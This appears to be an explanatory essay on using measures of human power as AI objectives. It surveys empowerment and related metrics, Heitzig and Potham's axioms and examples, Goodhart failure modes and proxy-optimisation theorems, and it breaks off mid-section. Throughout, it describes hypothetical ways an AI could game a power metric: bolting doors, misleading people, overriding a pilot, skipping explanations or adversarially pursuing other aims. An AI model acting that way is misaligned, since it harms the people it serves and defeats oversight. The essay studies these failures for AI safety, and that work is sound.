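# Can a measure of human power be trusted as an AI's objective? How a capable optimiser can satisfy the measure without empowering anyone

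## What a power metric is and what it means to satisfy one on paper

A power metric is a formula that assigns a number to human power, meaning a person's ability to bring about any of a wide range of things they might want. Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) propose such formulas as objectives for AI systems. A system built this way would look for actions that keep many things possible for people and let them choose, rather than trying to work out what a given person wants and then deliver it.

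The idea grew out of information theory. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed a measure of how much control an animal or robot has over what it later senses. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) applied the measure to robots working around people, with aims similar to those of Asimov's fictional laws. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) gives the most developed version so far, deriving an objective for a system that interacts with many people over a long time.

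All of these proposals need a number that a machine can compute. An optimiser, which is a system that searches for the actions scoring highest on its objective, then tries to raise that number. But a capable optimiser might raise it without making anyone able to do more than before.

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the proposal with a person facing four doors, A to D, which a robot operates. The person wants to get through C. A robot that tries to infer the goal guesses B, which is wrong. A robot that follows a power metric opens both B and C without guessing the goal. Opening A or D as well would add nothing, because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C. So the metric should count the distinct places the person could get to rather than the open doors.

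They also ran a simulation in which heavy blocks hemmed in a person on all four sides. One robot treated every square as a possible goal and tried to infer the right one. Over 100 trials, it got the person to the goal half the time, and failed when it pushed a block onto the goal. A robot that raised the person's empowerment succeeded every time, but more slowly, averaging 4.8 steps against 2.57 for a robot that had correctly narrowed the goal to two candidates.

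### The parts of a score

A building with three rooms and one locked door is enough to show how the computation works. A person is in the sitting room. An open doorway leads to the kitchen, a locked door leads to the workshop, and a robot holds the key. The example ends at five o'clock. To compute a score, the robot needs:

- States, the ways things can be. Here a state records the time, where the person is and whether the door is locked.
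- Actions. The person can stay put or try a door; the robot can lock, unlock or wait.
- A world model, which represents the possible states and actions and gives the probability that certain actions in one state lead to another.
- A human behaviour model, the part of the world model that predicts how the person would act for each goal they might have.
- A goal set, the list of possible goals over which the metric counts. Here there are three: to be in the sitting room, the kitchen or the workshop at five.
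- The robot's own policy, the rule by which it picks its actions. A robot that relocks the workshop whenever someone comes near has closed it off as surely as a wall would.

The robot doesn't know which goal the person has, so for each possible goal it computes the chance that the person would reach it if they tried. In Heitzig and Potham's metric, a person who is certain to reach whichever of k goals they choose has log₂ k bits of power. With the workshop locked, the person has two such goals and therefore one bit of power. Unlocking the door adds a third goal, which raises their power to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Because the scale is logarithmic, going from one option to two adds one bit, as does going from fifty to a hundred.

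Uncertain options count for less. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, compare a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses. If the metric squares each probability before adding them up, which is the setting they favour, the choice between certain outcomes scores one bit. The choice between coin tosses has four possible results, each with probability one half, and scores zero bits. By the same rule, if the workshop lock sticks half the time, unlocking it raises the person's score from 1 bit to about 1.17.

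The score can depend as much on the robot's model of human behaviour as on whether the door is locked. Suppose the robot unlocks the workshop without telling the person, and its model predicts that someone who thinks a door is locked won't try it. The predicted chance of the person reaching the workshop is then still zero, and the score stays at one bit. To raise the score, the robot has to tell the person that the door is unlocked.

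### Four families of metric

The oldest family is channel-capacity empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues treat an agent's actions as a signal sent into the world and received by the agent's own sensors some steps later. They measure the mutual information between the two, which is how much information, in bits, the later sensor reading gives about the earlier actions. Empowerment is the largest value this can take over all the ways of choosing the actions. It is zero when nothing the agent does affects what it senses. If each action has a fixed effect, it is the logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can tell apart. In the three-room building it gives 1 bit and then 1.58, as before. Because it is a maximum over every way the person might act, it rises as soon as the door is unlocked, whether or not the person knows. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment – an Introduction*,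 note that the pattern of actions that achieves the maximum differs from the way an empowerment-driven agent acts. The formula does not include goals. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a creature living in total darkness that can produce a flash its own eyes can see. Selecting for empowerment preserves both the eyes and the flash, whether or not they are useful.

Reachability comes from work on a different problem, how to stop a robot from doing needless damage while it finishes a task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, score how easily an agent could get from one state to another if it acted as well as possible. A state it can reach with certainty in three steps scores the discount factor cubed, or 0.73 at a discount of 0.9. Their penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states, compared with a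 baseline in which the agent had done nothing at its last step. They subtract this penalty from the task reward. An agent can therefore break eggs when its task is to make an omelette, but the penalty for breaking a vase outweighs the reward gained by saving a few steps. The choice of baseline matters a great deal. When they compared against the starting state instead, the agent had a reason to take a sushi dish off a conveyor belt before a customer could eat it, since eating is irreversible.

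Attainable utility replaces states with reward functions, which are rules for scoring what happens. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions besides its main one. For each, they compare the best score available after an action with the best score available after doing nothing, and they penalise the sum of the absolute differences. The auxiliary functions can be random. Five were enough to produce cautious behaviour in small grid worlds, probably because breaking things tends to interfere with many objectives at once, including the correct one, which nobody specified. The penalty covers gains as well as losses because an agent that evades shutdown gains ability. The simplest version still failed a test with an off-switch because it looked only one step ahead. It gave a penalty of 1 unit for disabling the switch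 early, whereas a comparison with being shut down would have given a penalty of 250 at the setting they used.

Both of these families score what the agent itself could still do, so neither measures human power directly. For example, a robot that holds the key to a workshop loses almost nothing when the workshop is locked, even if people can't get in.

Heitzig and Potham describe goal-attainment capability as a hybrid of reachability and attainable utility. For each goal, it is the discounted probability that the person reaches the goal if they pursue it and act as the behaviour model predicts. The metric then combines these probabilities over the whole goal set, giving extra weight to goals the person can reach reliably.

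Goal-attainment power and channel capacity give different results if someone unlocks the workshop but swaps the signs on the kitchen and workshop doors. The person trusts the signs and has no time to turn back. Their actions still lead to three different places, so channel capacity stays at 1.58 bits. But they reach the wrong room whenever they want the kitchen or the workshop. The only goal they still achieve is staying in the sitting room, so goal-attainment power drops to zero bits.

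### Computed power, actual power and the two gaps

Three quantities are easy to confuse. The first, computed power, is the value the metric's formula gives when the system evaluates it on its own model. The second is the value the same formula would give if the model were perfectly accurate. The third is the power that people care about, which may not match any formula. A system satisfies a metric on paper when it raises computed power without increasing actual power, meaning what people can in fact bring about.

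Model error is the gap between the formula's value on the system's model and its value in the real world. Suppose the robot unlocks the workshop and computes 1.58 bits, but a heavy shelf on the far side blocks the door. The true value is still 1 bit, so the robot has counted 0.58 bits that nobody has. Physical errors like this are fairly easy to catch, but errors about people are harder, because the formula depends on what a person would do in pursuit of goals they may never have, and no record of their behaviour contains that. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves several results about goal-attainment power and states explicitly that a result computed from a model of a human applies to the actual human only as far as the model is accurate. Shortcuts in the calculation can do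 similar harm. When Du and colleagues replaced empowerment with an approximation that needs less computation in their block-moving task, one of the 100 people trapped in a corner no longer reached the goal, and they note that the approximation can occasionally lead the robot to block the goal.

Definition error is the gap between power as the formula defines it and power as people care about it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case in which this is the only error, because a robot models the situation perfectly and measures channel capacity correctly. A person has four possible goals and three time steps, and the robot decides which of two sets of controls will respond. The first is a board of seven switches that do nothing except flip. At each step the person can flip one switch or leave the board alone, which gives eight options per step, 512 sequences over three steps, and a channel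 capacity of 9 bits. The second set lets the person reach whichever of the four goals they want, with certainty, and has a capacity of about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximises channel capacity therefore gives the person the switches and blocks every goal.

That board is contrived, but the two kinds of metric also disagree in situations that weren't designed to separate them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random one-step environments of 50 states each and ranked the states twice, by channel capacity and by a quantity that rises and falls with goal-attainment power. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.58, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They add that the set-up favoured agreement, because every outcome was a possible goal for someone.

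Counting goals doesn't solve the problem either, because someone has to decide which goals to count. The goal set for the three-room building doesn't include leaving, so a robot could unlock the workshop, bolt the front door and correctly report a gain of 0.58 bits under the definition it was given.

The two errors can be hard to tell apart. If designers write the goal set by hand, an omission is a fault in the definition. But Heitzig and Potham expect to derive goal sets from what large language models have learned about human goals in general, so a flaw in what the system learned becomes a flaw in what it counts. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. Better data and more careful prediction reduce model error, but even a perfect world model would not have helped the person at the switchboard.

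Heitzig and Potham make the same distinction when they explain why their robot uses soft maximisation, choosing higher-scoring actions more often but not always the highest. They write that some actions will only seem empowering, either because the model is wrong or because the metrics will "almost certainly miss some subtle but potentially important aspects" of power. Full maximisation might drive those missing aspects into a bad state. This concern reflects Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once someone makes it a target.

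### Where the positions part

People disagree about how much weight the law deserves here. Supporters of power-based objectives argue that a formula built on many possible goals is safer than a guess at one person's actual goal, because a wrong guess can do damage that keeping many options open would have avoided. Critics reply that this holds only while the optimiser's search is weak. They argue that any fixed formula has gaps, that a strong optimiser will find them, and that a more elaborate formula only moves them.

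A view between these two is that a power metric is useful if the system doesn't optimise it too strongly. The system might maximise the metric softly, or pursue some other task on the condition that computed power doesn't fall. People might also use the metric only as a gauge and never reward the system for raising it. Heitzig and Potham's proposal belongs in this middle group, and they call for independent researchers to attack the whole approach. In the paper with the switchboard, Heitzig and his co-authors don't claim that any of the measures they compare is a safe objective by itself.

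The disagreement comes down to a few questions:

- Can a system raise the score by cutting people's options, or by changing what they choose or want?
- Can it raise the score by shaping the world model, the data that feed the model, or the people whose behaviour the model predicts?
- What happens to the kinds of power that the formula leaves out while a system works hard on the kinds it includes?
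- What would someone have to show before relying on the objective? Good behaviour in ordinary tests may not be enough, because a capable optimiser could pick exactly the action that the tests never covered.

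## The case for making human power an AI's objective

An AI system that acts for people over many years needs some standard for judging whether it serves them well. The obvious plan is to find out what they want, and assistance games formalise it. The system starts out unsure of a person's utility function (a numerical ranking of everything that could happen) and learns it through interaction. Heitzig and Potham object that this works only if a true utility function exists and the evidence can identify it. They cite work arguing that human goals change and that behaviour doesn't identify them. Very different goals can explain the same choices, so a longer record of behaviour may not settle what a person wanted.

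Knowing what a person can do is different from knowing what they want. A robot can work out that a locked door cuts someone off from a workshop without knowing why anyone would want to go there. Heitzig and Potham call this kind of knowledge structural, because it concerns which states are possible, which actions are available and what those actions are likely to lead to.

The robot still has to understand people to some extent. Its model of human behaviour has to represent habits, social norms and what people expect of one another, and Heitzig and Potham acknowledged in 2025 that these parts depend heavily on meaning. They argue that the system needs less of this knowledge than one that infers goals. Its mistakes would plausibly also do less damage. If it misjudges how someone would pursue one goal out of a thousand, the score changes slightly, whereas a robot that serves a single goal and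 gets that goal wrong directs all its effort at the wrong thing. This reasoning assumes the errors are scattered, since a flaw in the behaviour model that distorts every goal in the same direction wouldn't average out.

Heitzig and Potham also make a moral case, drawing on Amartya Sen's capability approach, which judges how well off people are by what they can do and be. They note that consequentialists, Kantians and virtue ethicists have all defended a duty to empower others, especially people with little power. They also worry that automated decisions could gradually disempower people. Their working hypothesis is that a robot with no beliefs about people's goals could be safe and useful. If that proves too strict, they suggest that the robot give more weight to likelier goals as it learns about someone, which would gradually make it more like an ordinary assistant.

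### One person's power

The August 2026 version of the metric starts with a single goal, which is a set of states that would satisfy it. Goal-attainment capability, C, is 1 if the current state is already in that set and 0 if the world has come to an end state outside it. Otherwise:

C = discount factor × expected value of C one step later

The expectation is over what the robot will do, what the person would do to pursue this goal, and what other people would do, averaged over the goals they might have.

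Heitzig and Potham support this with a set of axioms, or conditions that they think any sensible measure should meet. Capability should depend only on the probabilities of what could happen, be zero exactly when the goal is out of reach, and follow from the capabilities one step later. The independence axiom requires that whatever two prospects have in common should not affect which is better. Together, the axioms imply that C is some kind of average over next steps, but not which kind. Heitzig and Potham pick the simplest, a plain average times a discount, which they say is a pragmatic choice. C is therefore a discounted probability partly because of the axioms and partly because of that choice.

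The second step combines the capabilities for all goals into one person's power:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ, summed over the goal set

Here the axioms do more of the work:

- Every goal counts alike, and a goal whose capability is the same in two situations doesn't affect which situation is better. These conditions force a sum in which each capability goes through the same function.
- Reliability is worth having. Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one should raise power. This forces the function to be convex, meaning that it curves upwards.
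- Slowing everything down by the same factor shouldn't change which situation ranks higher. This forces the function to be a power of C, with an exponent ζ above 1.
- Power in unrelated parts of life should add up. Someone with four choices of meal and eight choices of route has 2 + 3 = 5 bits, which matches the 32 combinations. This forces the logarithm.

The parameter ζ therefore sets how much reliability matters. The earlier coin-toss example used ζ = 2, which squares each probability. A person with a 50% chance of reaching each of two goals then has a sum of 0.5 and a score of −1 bit. If the chances become 90% and 10%, the sum rises to 0.82 and the score to about −0.29 bits, even though the two chances still add up to 100%.

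Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2 for its symmetry. A person who can pick any of eight outcomes has 3 bits of power. If the outcome is random whatever the person does, the formula gives −3 bits at ζ = 2, and the two scores mirror each other only at that value. This symmetry is mathematically neat, but it isn't evidence of how much people care about reliability compared with variety. Someone who values long shots might want a lower ζ.

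### Adding up people, time and chance

The third step combines everyone's power at one moment:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summed over people

The term 2^(−ξI) can be read as each person's penalty, which shrinks as their power grows, and the aggregate P rises when the total penalty falls. This form also comes from axioms. Everyone counts equally, and anyone whose power is the same in two situations doesn't affect the ranking of those situations. Adding an all-powerful person changes nothing, because the measure is meant to track disempowerment. Delays that affect everyone equally don't alter the ranking either. The last axiom can be either that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one is an improvement, or that no gain to one person can make up for certain losses to another who started with equal power.

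The parameter ξ sets how strongly the measure protects the people with least power. Suppose ξ = 1 and two people each have one binary choice, which is one bit. Each person's penalty is ½, so the total is 1 and P is 0. Now a robot takes away the first person's choice and gives the second person any amount of power. The first penalty rises to 2⁰ = 1. The second falls towards zero but never reaches it, so the total stays above 1 and P stays below 0, and no gain to the second person can make up for the loss of the first person's last choice.

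The protection is narrow. If one person loses their only choice while the second goes from one bit to ten, P falls from 0 to only about −0.0014. With two beneficiaries, the protection fails. Three people at one bit each have a total penalty of 1.5. If one loses their choice and the other two rise to 3 bits each, the total falls to 1 + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1.25, which counts as an improvement. The general result in Heitzig and Potham's paper is that a person's last choice is safe against gains to k other people, each starting from one bit, if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting one person against a million such beneficiaries would require a ξ of about 20.

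Most people have far more than one bit, though, which makes one person's last choice harder to outweigh. At ξ = 1, giving unlimited power to someone who already has ten bits improves the total by only 1/1024, so more than 512 such people would have to gain it to outweigh the loss of that choice. When no one's last bit is at stake, the measure allows trade-offs quite freely. Heitzig and Potham calculate that at ξ = 1, taking one option from someone who has many can be offset by giving two more to a person with the same number, or five more to a person with twice as many.

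Protecting power is also different from sharing resources equally. The robot splits resources evenly if a person's power in bits rises in proportion to their resources or with diminishing returns, but not if it rises steeply enough. In one of the paper's examples, each of two people has power equal to the square of their share, and the robot gives everything to one of them.

Oddly, the formula makes P fall when someone is born, however well that person's life goes, because each additional person with finite power adds a penalty. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of population ethics to arise when the measure covers very large groups, as they do in welfare economics.

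The last two steps deal with time and uncertainty:

T = −log₂ Σ γ^u · 2^(−ηP), summed over future steps u

L = −log₂ E[2^(−ρT)], averaged over possible futures

T scores one particular course of events, and L, the quantity that the robot tries to raise, scores the whole spread of possible courses. The robot's discount factor γ sets how much the near future counts compared with the distant future. η sets the penalty for ups and downs over time. With one person, two periods, no discounting, and ξ and η both at 1, two bits in each period gives T = 1, while one bit followed by three gives about 0.68, although the average is the same. ρ sets the penalty for risk. If η and ρ are both 1 and only one period is left, two bits for certain score 2, while a coin toss between one bit and three scores about 1.68.

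For each of these last steps, the axioms allow three forms, including a plain sum over time and a plain average over futures. Heitzig and Potham choose the forms that penalise unevenness and risk because they want the robot to have those incentives. Setting ρ to 1 has a computational advantage, because only then can the robot calculate L step by step, working backwards from the end.

They also chose to combine power across people first and across time second, mostly for practical reasons. The reverse order, which their appendix sets out, would first score each person's whole life and then compare lives. Neither order is obviously right, and a person who is powerless this year and powerful next year may fare differently under the two.

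The axioms have the advantage of making the proposal easier to criticise than a formula that someone simply wrote down, because a reader who dislikes the result can ask which condition to give up. Heitzig and Potham concede that some of the conditions, especially those on inequality, may look extreme, and defend them on the grounds that each person has some minimal rights that nobody may trade away. But the axioms show only that the formula fits certain ideas about power, not that a robot acting on it, even one that maximises it softly, will behave well. Heitzig and Potham turn to small worked cases for evidence of that.

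### Promises and second questions

A robot that doesn't know what a person wants may seem unable to follow instructions. Heitzig and Potham argue that it would follow them anyway, because it would give people a reliable way of telling it what to do. In their 2025 example, a person wants the robot to perform either task A or task B, and there are two buttons that the robot can give any meaning. At ζ = 2, the formula gives these scores:

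| What the robot does | Chance of getting A if the person wants A | Chance of getting B if the person wants B | Power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Performs A at once | 1 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Waits for a button press but keeps its plan secret | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 bit |
| Promises what each button will do, and the person never slips | 1 | 1 | 1 bit |
| Makes the same promise, and the person slips 10% of the time | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.70 bits |

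The secret plan is the worst option because the person can only guess which button to press. The promise is better than acting at once if the person presses the right button more than about 71% of the time. The robot never has to guess the goal because the person reveals it by choosing a button.

The 2025 model gets this result partly by assuming that people expect the worst of any action the robot hasn't ruled out. Under that assumption, a promise that rules actions out makes them better off. Heitzig and Potham say they adopted the assumption for the incentive it creates, not for realism. It makes no difference in the button example, because a person who expects an average outcome still has to guess.

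The 2026 paper has a more general proof with a milder assumption. Heitzig and Potham consider one perfectly rational person who gives some probability to every action the robot hasn't ruled out. The robot can bind itself to a complete plan and always takes the highest-scoring action. If it commits to exactly what it would have done anyway, the person knows the plan and can choose the best response to it for every goal. Someone acting on less accurate beliefs can't do better for any goal and will usually do worse. Every step in calculating the metric rises with capability, so committing never lowers the score. A robot that maximises channel capacity lacks this incentive to commit, because its metric takes no account of what people believe.

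The result depends on the robot's promise being binding. The proof assumes the robot can make such a promise and doesn't explain how a real system would acquire that ability or how people would check that it had. Nobody could take in every detail of a complicated plan, either. Heitzig and Potham suggest that if there were only a few buttons, the robot would look for the few plans that together serve the widest range of goals and label one button with each.

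Their second result concerns mistakes. A person orders A or B, and the robot may require them to repeat the order a set number of times before it acts. Each time, the person may say the wrong thing. If the answers don't agree, the process starts again. More questions catch more errors but take more time. In the 2026 version, with a 10% error rate and a human discount factor of 0.99, the robot asks back once. In the 2025 version it asked back twice.

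The difference comes from one detail. The 2025 formula discounts the rounds that fail but not the final round that succeeds, while the 2026 formula discounts them all. Putting the numbers into both formulas gives the person's capability for whichever task they want:

| Times the robot asks back | 2026 formula | 2025 formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.964 | 0.984 |
| 2 | 0.958 | 0.988 |
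| 3 | 0.941 | 0.980 |

In both versions, asking at least once scores much better than not asking. The versions differ on whether a second question is worth asking, where the scores are very close. One extra question matters little, but the example shows how a seemingly minor technical choice can change what the robot does. This sensitivity would be hard to notice in a larger model, where nobody can tabulate the alternatives.

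Under the 2026 formula, the robot also responds sensibly to the person's patience and to the error rate. It asks back twice if the discount factor is 0.999 instead of 0.99, since a patient person loses less by waiting. It also asks twice if the error rate rises to 30%, but doesn't ask back at all at 50%, because the person's answers then carry no information.

These figures are all for a robot whose objective counts only people's current power. Heitzig and Potham note that a robot whose objective also counted later power would ask more often, because the person keeps the choice while the robot delays. It would still obey eventually, because if it never did, the person could never reach the goal and the option would add nothing to the score.

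Proponents expect the same objective to make a robot follow social norms. If most drivers keep right and expect others to do so, a robot that drives on the left causes collisions, which leave people with less power. The robot therefore keeps right, even though nobody wrote that rule into its objective. If it met a single driver who habitually keeps right, it would also promise to stay on the right.

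Other cases cover how many options the robot would offer and whether it would let people switch it off. Heitzig and Potham also list some less desirable incentives, including one to mislead people about each other's behaviour. The encouraging results come from models with one or two people and a short list of possible actions. They show that the desirable incentives exist, but not how strong they would be relative to all the others in a world with millions of possible actions.

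### A key, a door and five runs

For an experiment in the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham also built a gridworld, a simulated floor plan divided into squares, with one robot and one simulated human. The human wants to reach a green square but can't open the locked door in the way. The robot doesn't know this goal and treats every open square as a possible goal. There is a key somewhere on the map.

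Training had two phases, both using tabular Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of how good each action is in each state and updates the entries by trial and error. In the first phase, the simulated human learned to pursue each possible goal. In the second, the robot learned to raise human power given that behaviour. The settings were ζ = 2, ξ = 1 and η = 1.1, with both discount factors at 0.99.

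Heitzig and Potham ran the training five times with different random seeds, and each time the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move out of the way. A robot standing in the doorway would have blocked the human as effectively as the lock did. The training included no reward for helping the human reach the green square. The largest increases in the robot's score came from giving the human access to squares that had been out of reach.

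This is a fair demonstration that the formula can be computed, that a robot can learn from it, and that it can produce several useful steps in sequence, but the test shows little else. Five successes out of five would not be very surprising even if the true success rate were 60%. All five runs used the same map, and Heitzig and Potham don't report how a robot with a different objective would do on it, so the difficulty of the task is hard to judge. Only one human was present, so the runs didn't test the method for weighing people against each other.

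The experiment is limited as evidence that the metric can be trusted, mainly because the robot had hardly any way to go wrong. Its model of the human matched the simulated human exactly, so it had none of the errors that a model of real people would have. The map also offered no action that would raise computed power without raising actual power. Testing whether a robot would exploit such an action would require a world that contains one and a robot capable of finding it.

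The August 2026 paper doesn't add to this evidence. Heitzig and Potham leave testing and methods for larger worlds to a companion paper, and they say an assessment in large, safety-critical settings with real people is crucially needed.

### Other advocates and the hoarding objection

Salge and Polani's 2017 proposal makes a similar case with an older metric, channel capacity. It also avoids guessing what a person wants, but it concentrates on one human at a time. Heitzig and Potham object that this line of work neglects people's goals, as the switchboard example showed, ignores their limited rationality, and has no way to weigh one person's power against another's.

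A bolder argument has circulated in online discussions of AI alignment. It begins with instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any long-term goal gives an agent reasons to acquire the same things, such as knowledge, health, wealth and influence. People usually raise this as a danger, because an AI with nearly any goal might seek power for itself. But supporters of the argument reason that if power serves almost every long-term goal, an AI that seeks power on a person's behalf will do roughly what that person would do in its place if they were far-sighted enough, whatever their values are.

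The mathematical version of the claim is that as the discount factor approaches 1, so that the distant future counts almost as much as today, the plans that maximise someone's power converge on the plans that maximise their utility. Supporters accept that this doesn't hold for every utility function, such as that of someone who wants to die. But if it holds widely enough, an AI wouldn't need a detailed model of human values.

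Critics reply that people want power partly in order to use it, even when using it leaves them with less. An AI that maximised a person's long-run power would have them accumulate money and never spend it. People also value some things that involve giving up options on purpose. A tourist who boards a deep-sea submarine gives up most options for several hours, and a protester who chains herself to a tree gives up even more. An AI that kept their options open would get in their way.

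The critics can also point to an experiment by Du and colleagues, whose robots opened doors and moved blocks in the earlier examples. The group built a system to help a human pilot land a simulated spacecraft. When they gave human empowerment too much weight, the system tended to override the pilot and keep the craft hovering, because landing reduces empowerment by limiting where the craft can go next.

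Supporters answer that the game is too short. If fuel were limited, crashes were fatal and the pilot had years of life ahead, landing safely would clearly be the best way to preserve the pilot's power. They add that much apparent spending is an exchange, as when someone pays for dinner with friends and gains closer ties. But they concede that an expensive meal eaten alone gives up power for pleasure, and that a long horizon favours saving. They suggest that the AI could use learned human values for short-term matters and power for long-term ones, or discount the future at the same rate as people do.

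Both remedies have drawbacks. The power objective was meant to make learned human values unnecessary, so bringing them back for everyday decisions weakens the argument considerably. Matching the discount rate means choosing a horizon, and the critics point out that the AI hovers if the horizon is too short and hoards if it is too long.

Heitzig and Potham's metric handles the problem better than channel capacity does, because it calculates capability from what the robot will do. A robot that always stopped the pilot from landing would have to score the goal of landing at zero. The same applies to spending savings that the robot would never let anyone spend. But a robot that values later power still has a reason to delay the landing, because the pilot's other options are gone afterwards. How long it would wait depends on the discount factors and on how it weighs a choice that someone makes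 now against the choices they could still make later. The confirmation example suggests that small changes to the formula could affect how long it waits.

Heitzig and Potham present their case tentatively. They say power-based objectives might be safer than the usual reward-based ones, and they ask the field to debate the two approaches much as economists and philosophers have debated welfare and capability. In both versions, they rank red-teaming, in which outsiders attack the approach, as the most important next step. They want the attacks to cover the formula and the other parts of such a system: how it learns its world model, how much detail the model contains, and who or what selects the possible goals. They warn that faults in any of these parts could lead the robot into "wishful thinking" about what people can do.

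## The case that any fixed measure of power will fail under strong optimisation

Critics of power-based objectives usually begin with Goodhart's law rather than a fault in one formula. They point out that a power metric becomes a target as soon as a robot acts to raise it. But the law is a rule of thumb, and how far it applies depends on what makes a measure diverge from the thing it is meant to measure.

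### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms by which optimising a measure can fail to achieve the goal behind it. For a power metric, the measure is computed power and the goal is actual power.

Regressional failure comes from ordinary error. Even when a system's estimates are right on average, picking the plan with the highest estimate favours plans whose power has been overestimated. For example, a system might compare 100 plans, all of which would leave people with exactly 3 bits of power. If each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 bit, the largest of the 100 errors averages about 2.5 bits. The chosen plan therefore appears to give about 5.5 bits on average, while people still have 3. With 10,000 plans, it would appear to give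 about 6.9.

Manheim and Garrabrant regard this kind of failure as unavoidable for any inexact measure, but it can be fairly harmless. If the plans really differ in the power they give people, a high estimate partly reflects a real advantage, so a wider search still finds better plans. Rare, very large errors are more dangerous. Suppose one plan in 1,000 contains a modelling fault that multiplies the apparent number of reachable goals by about a million, adding 20 bits to its estimated power. A search through 100 plans will probably include no faulty plan, but a search through 10,000 will almost certainly find one and choose it. The table gives the average actual power, in bits, under the plan that looks best. In the second and third rows, the plans' true values vary around 3 bits with a standard deviation of 1.

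| Case | 100 plans | 10,000 plans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All plans equally good | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Plans differ, ordinary errors only | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Plans differ, and one in 1,000 has the fault | 4.6 | 4.1 |

In the last row, searching a hundred times more widely leaves people worse off.

Extremal failure happens when optimisation pushes the world outside the range in which anyone checked the measure. Suppose a system offers people simple two-way choices and has seen them pick correctly 95% of the time at ten choices an hour. By Heitzig and Potham's formula, with their preferred setting of ζ = 2, each choice is worth about 0.85 bits, and power in unrelated parts of life adds up. The system therefore plans 3,600 choices an hour, one every second, and computes about 3,070 bits by assuming people will still be 95% accurate. If people press buttons at random at that pace, the same formula with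 a correct model gives −3,600 bits.

Causal failure happens when the system's own action breaks the relationship it relied on. Survey data might show that people gain about one bit of power each time their savings double. That relationship implies that giving everyone a thousand times their present savings would add about ten bits per person. But the new money would raise prices, and people could buy roughly what they bought before. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a regulator who uses a correct model of wind speeds to place windmills, but builds so many that the wind changes. In the crudest version, the system sets the measure directly, as a teacher does by altering grades.

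Adversarial failure requires another party with its own aims. If a government paid care homes according to their residents' computed power, a home could offer a hundred nearly identical armchair activities and claim credit for about 6.6 bits of power. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story from colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. The other party could also be the AI system itself, if training rewarded it for computed power and it came to pursue something else.

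A better world model would prevent several of these failures. Heitzig and Potham's robot evaluates actions by their predicted consequences, so if its model predicted the price rise, the handout would not raise its score. The care home failure is harder to prevent, because the fault lies in what the formula treats as a separate goal. A robot that predicted perfectly what residents would do could still count a hundred goals.

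### What happens to whatever the proxy omits

A definition can also fail by leaving something out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove what happens when a robot strongly optimises an incomplete definition. In their model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes, all of which people value. A designer can include only some of them in the robot's objective, a proxy for what people want. The robot then keeps changing the world to raise the proxy.

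They make four main assumptions:

- People's true utility rises with every attribute, and the proxy rises with every attribute it mentions.
- Resources are limited, and raising any attribute uses some of them up.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it can't fall.
- The robot eventually gets as close as possible to the highest proxy score.

Their first theorem is that if the process settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum. Suppose an omitted attribute were still above its minimum. The robot could lower it slightly without reducing the proxy score and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy counts. The score would then rise, so the robot hadn't yet reached the highest score.

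Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the proxy covers only the first two. True utility is the sum of all four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The same arithmetic applies to human power if the four attributes are how many goals people can reach, how reliably they can reach them, how well they understand their options, and how free they are from pressure. Suppose each attribute starts at 4 and cannot fall below 0, and the proxy counts only the first two.

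True utility starts at 16 and the proxy at 8. If the robot uses up the spare resources first, the two counted attributes rise to about 5.8 each, which raises true utility to 19.7 and the proxy to 11.7. Once the spare resources run out, the robot can raise the proxy further only by taking from understanding and freedom from pressure. At the end, the counted attributes are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at 0. The proxy has reached its maximum of 14.1, but true utility has also fallen to 14.1, below its starting value of 16.

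Heitzig and Potham's metric partly protects people's understanding, because a person who doesn't know that a door is unlocked won't try it. Heitzig and Potham also expect their robot to teach people useful skills, which makes sense when a skill helps people reach their goals. But people may want to understand more than pressing the right button requires. A person with two labelled buttons, each of which reliably produces one result, has one bit of power whether or not they know how the robot does the task or what its side effects are. If explaining all this takes ten time steps and doesn't change which button they press, then at a discount factor of 0.99 the explanation lowers their power from 1 bit to about 0.71, so a robot that maximises their current power will skip it.

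Heitzig and Potham cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper when explaining why their robot doesn't maximise fully. That paper's second theorem depends on a condition called compactness, which means, roughly, that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can be enough to satisfy it. When the condition holds, true utility eventually falls below any given level, provided that the floor of some omitted attribute is low enough.

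### A philosopher's objection to the theorem

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Sven Neth accepts the first theorem but rejects compactness, the condition behind the second. Neth argues that it is too weak in one way and too strong in another.

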